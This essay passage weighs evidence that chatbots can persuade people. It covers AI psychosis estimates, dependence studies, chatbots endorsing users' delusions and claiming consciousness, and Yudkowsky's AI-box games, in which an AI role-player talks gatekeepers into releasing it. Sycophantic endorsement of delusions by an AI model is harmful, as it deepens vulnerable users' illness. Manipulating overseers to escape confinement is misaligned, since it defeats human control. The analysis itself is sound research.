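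In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed about 4,000 of his readers about people close to them. He estimated that one person in 10,000 a year develops what the press calls AI psychosis, or one in 100,000 if he counted only full psychosis in people without earlier risk factors. In a country of 6 million people, the stricter estimate would mean about 60 cases a year. It would normally have about 1,600 new cases of psychosis a year, and that total often moves up or down by 40 through chance alone, so the increase could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. The looser estimate would mean 600 cases, which should be visible if they were all new illnesses, but many would involve people who were already ill or whose beliefs fell short of psychosis.

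Chatbots have probably made some vulnerable people worse. There is a plausible mechanism, and in the transcripts, models endorse beliefs that a friend or doctor would have questioned. It is less certain that chatbots have caused psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

The evidence on dependence has a similar gap. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some described losing a friend. Their attachment was evidently strong, but it isn't a weakness as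 defined here if they endorse it on reflection, as some may.

### Who had warned about chatbots

Østergaard had asked in a 2023 editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that talking to something that seems human, while knowing it isn't, might feed delusions. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple conversation program, in the 1960s and was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. Psychiatrists have known since the nineteenth century that one person can come to share another's delusion when the two are close and isolated from others.

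These effects were therefore anticipated. They can be severe and may last for weeks or return later, but they seem to affect only a small minority. There is also little sign that anyone directed them, because nobody at the companies chose what the users would believe. The beliefs mostly grew out of the users' own interests, griefs and hopes.

The cases matter most for the middle claim because they involve weeks of daily conversation, which neither the persuasion trials nor advertising involved. Moore and colleagues (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be conscious were more common in longer conversations. These messages may have prolonged the conversations as much as they resulted from their length. Even so, a patient chatbot that always agrees may influence a few people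 much more than any short trial has, and an adversary could try to direct that influence. This would still be a known weakness exploited on a larger scale.

### People who were sure they would refuse

Unlike the people in the cases above, the two "gatekeepers" in the AI-box experiments of 2002 had resolved beforehand to resist. Both had said that nothing an AI could type would persuade them. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and talked by text for at least two hours with each gatekeeper, who alone could release it. Both let the AI out, although the first would have received $10 for keeping it in and the second $20.

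Yudkowsky later played three more games, for stakes in the thousands of dollars, and won one of them, which brought his total to three wins in five. The gatekeepers were far from a random sample of people determined to resist, since they knew the debate about AI and had chosen to play. Even with a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

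After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including stepping out of the role-play, but he can't stop talking before the time is up, consult friends or take a week to think, as a real guard could. If he asks for a week, the AI player can declare that it has passed.

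Neither side may reveal what happened apart from the result. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and insisting that they would have held out. But the secrecy also keeps anyone from knowing whether he exploited a weakness. He might, for example, have argued that a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. A gatekeeper who cared more about that than about $10 could have let him out and endorsed the decision afterwards. Some sceptics suspect collusion, though his two later losses make that less likely.

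Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage reports a win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of giving way. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One reader suggested answering every offer by agreeing that it might be true and refusing anyway, which would make the two-hour game boring. Players choose whether to report their games, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these posts.

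These games come closest of all the cases to the strong claim. The AI player chose the outcome, and some gatekeepers gave in after saying in advance that they wouldn't. But Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and has said he used no special trick. Curiosity, sympathy or a good argument could make some role-players give in even if the mind had no undiscovered weaknesses, so by the odds formula the games are only slight evidence for any of the three claims. They are better evidence that people overestimate how firmly they would resist, much as they overestimate how well they would notice a swapped photograph.

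A public contest in June 2025 left a much fuller record of how someone gave in. It took place on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The site's newsletter writer opened a market on whether users could persuade him to settle the market as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and later said he would have put his chance of holding out at about 80 per cent.

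Users threatened the author with bad ratings, offered him cat pictures and promised donations. The most persistent user sent him long messages every day, using AI to help write them and to search for personal details to mention. He also met the author in person and told him about a side bet with his son. By the last day, traders had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and the author settled the market as "yes". He thought about half the money might have gone to charity anyway.

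His resolve was never very firm, since he said during the contest that $10,000 in donations would certainly persuade him. Money, guilt and persistence are also familiar methods of persuasion. But he noticed that the harder one side pushed, the harder the users who had bet on "no" pushed back, and that both sides could use bribes and bad ratings. A gatekeeper in the AI-box game has no such allies, because the rules forbid him to talk to anyone but the AI.
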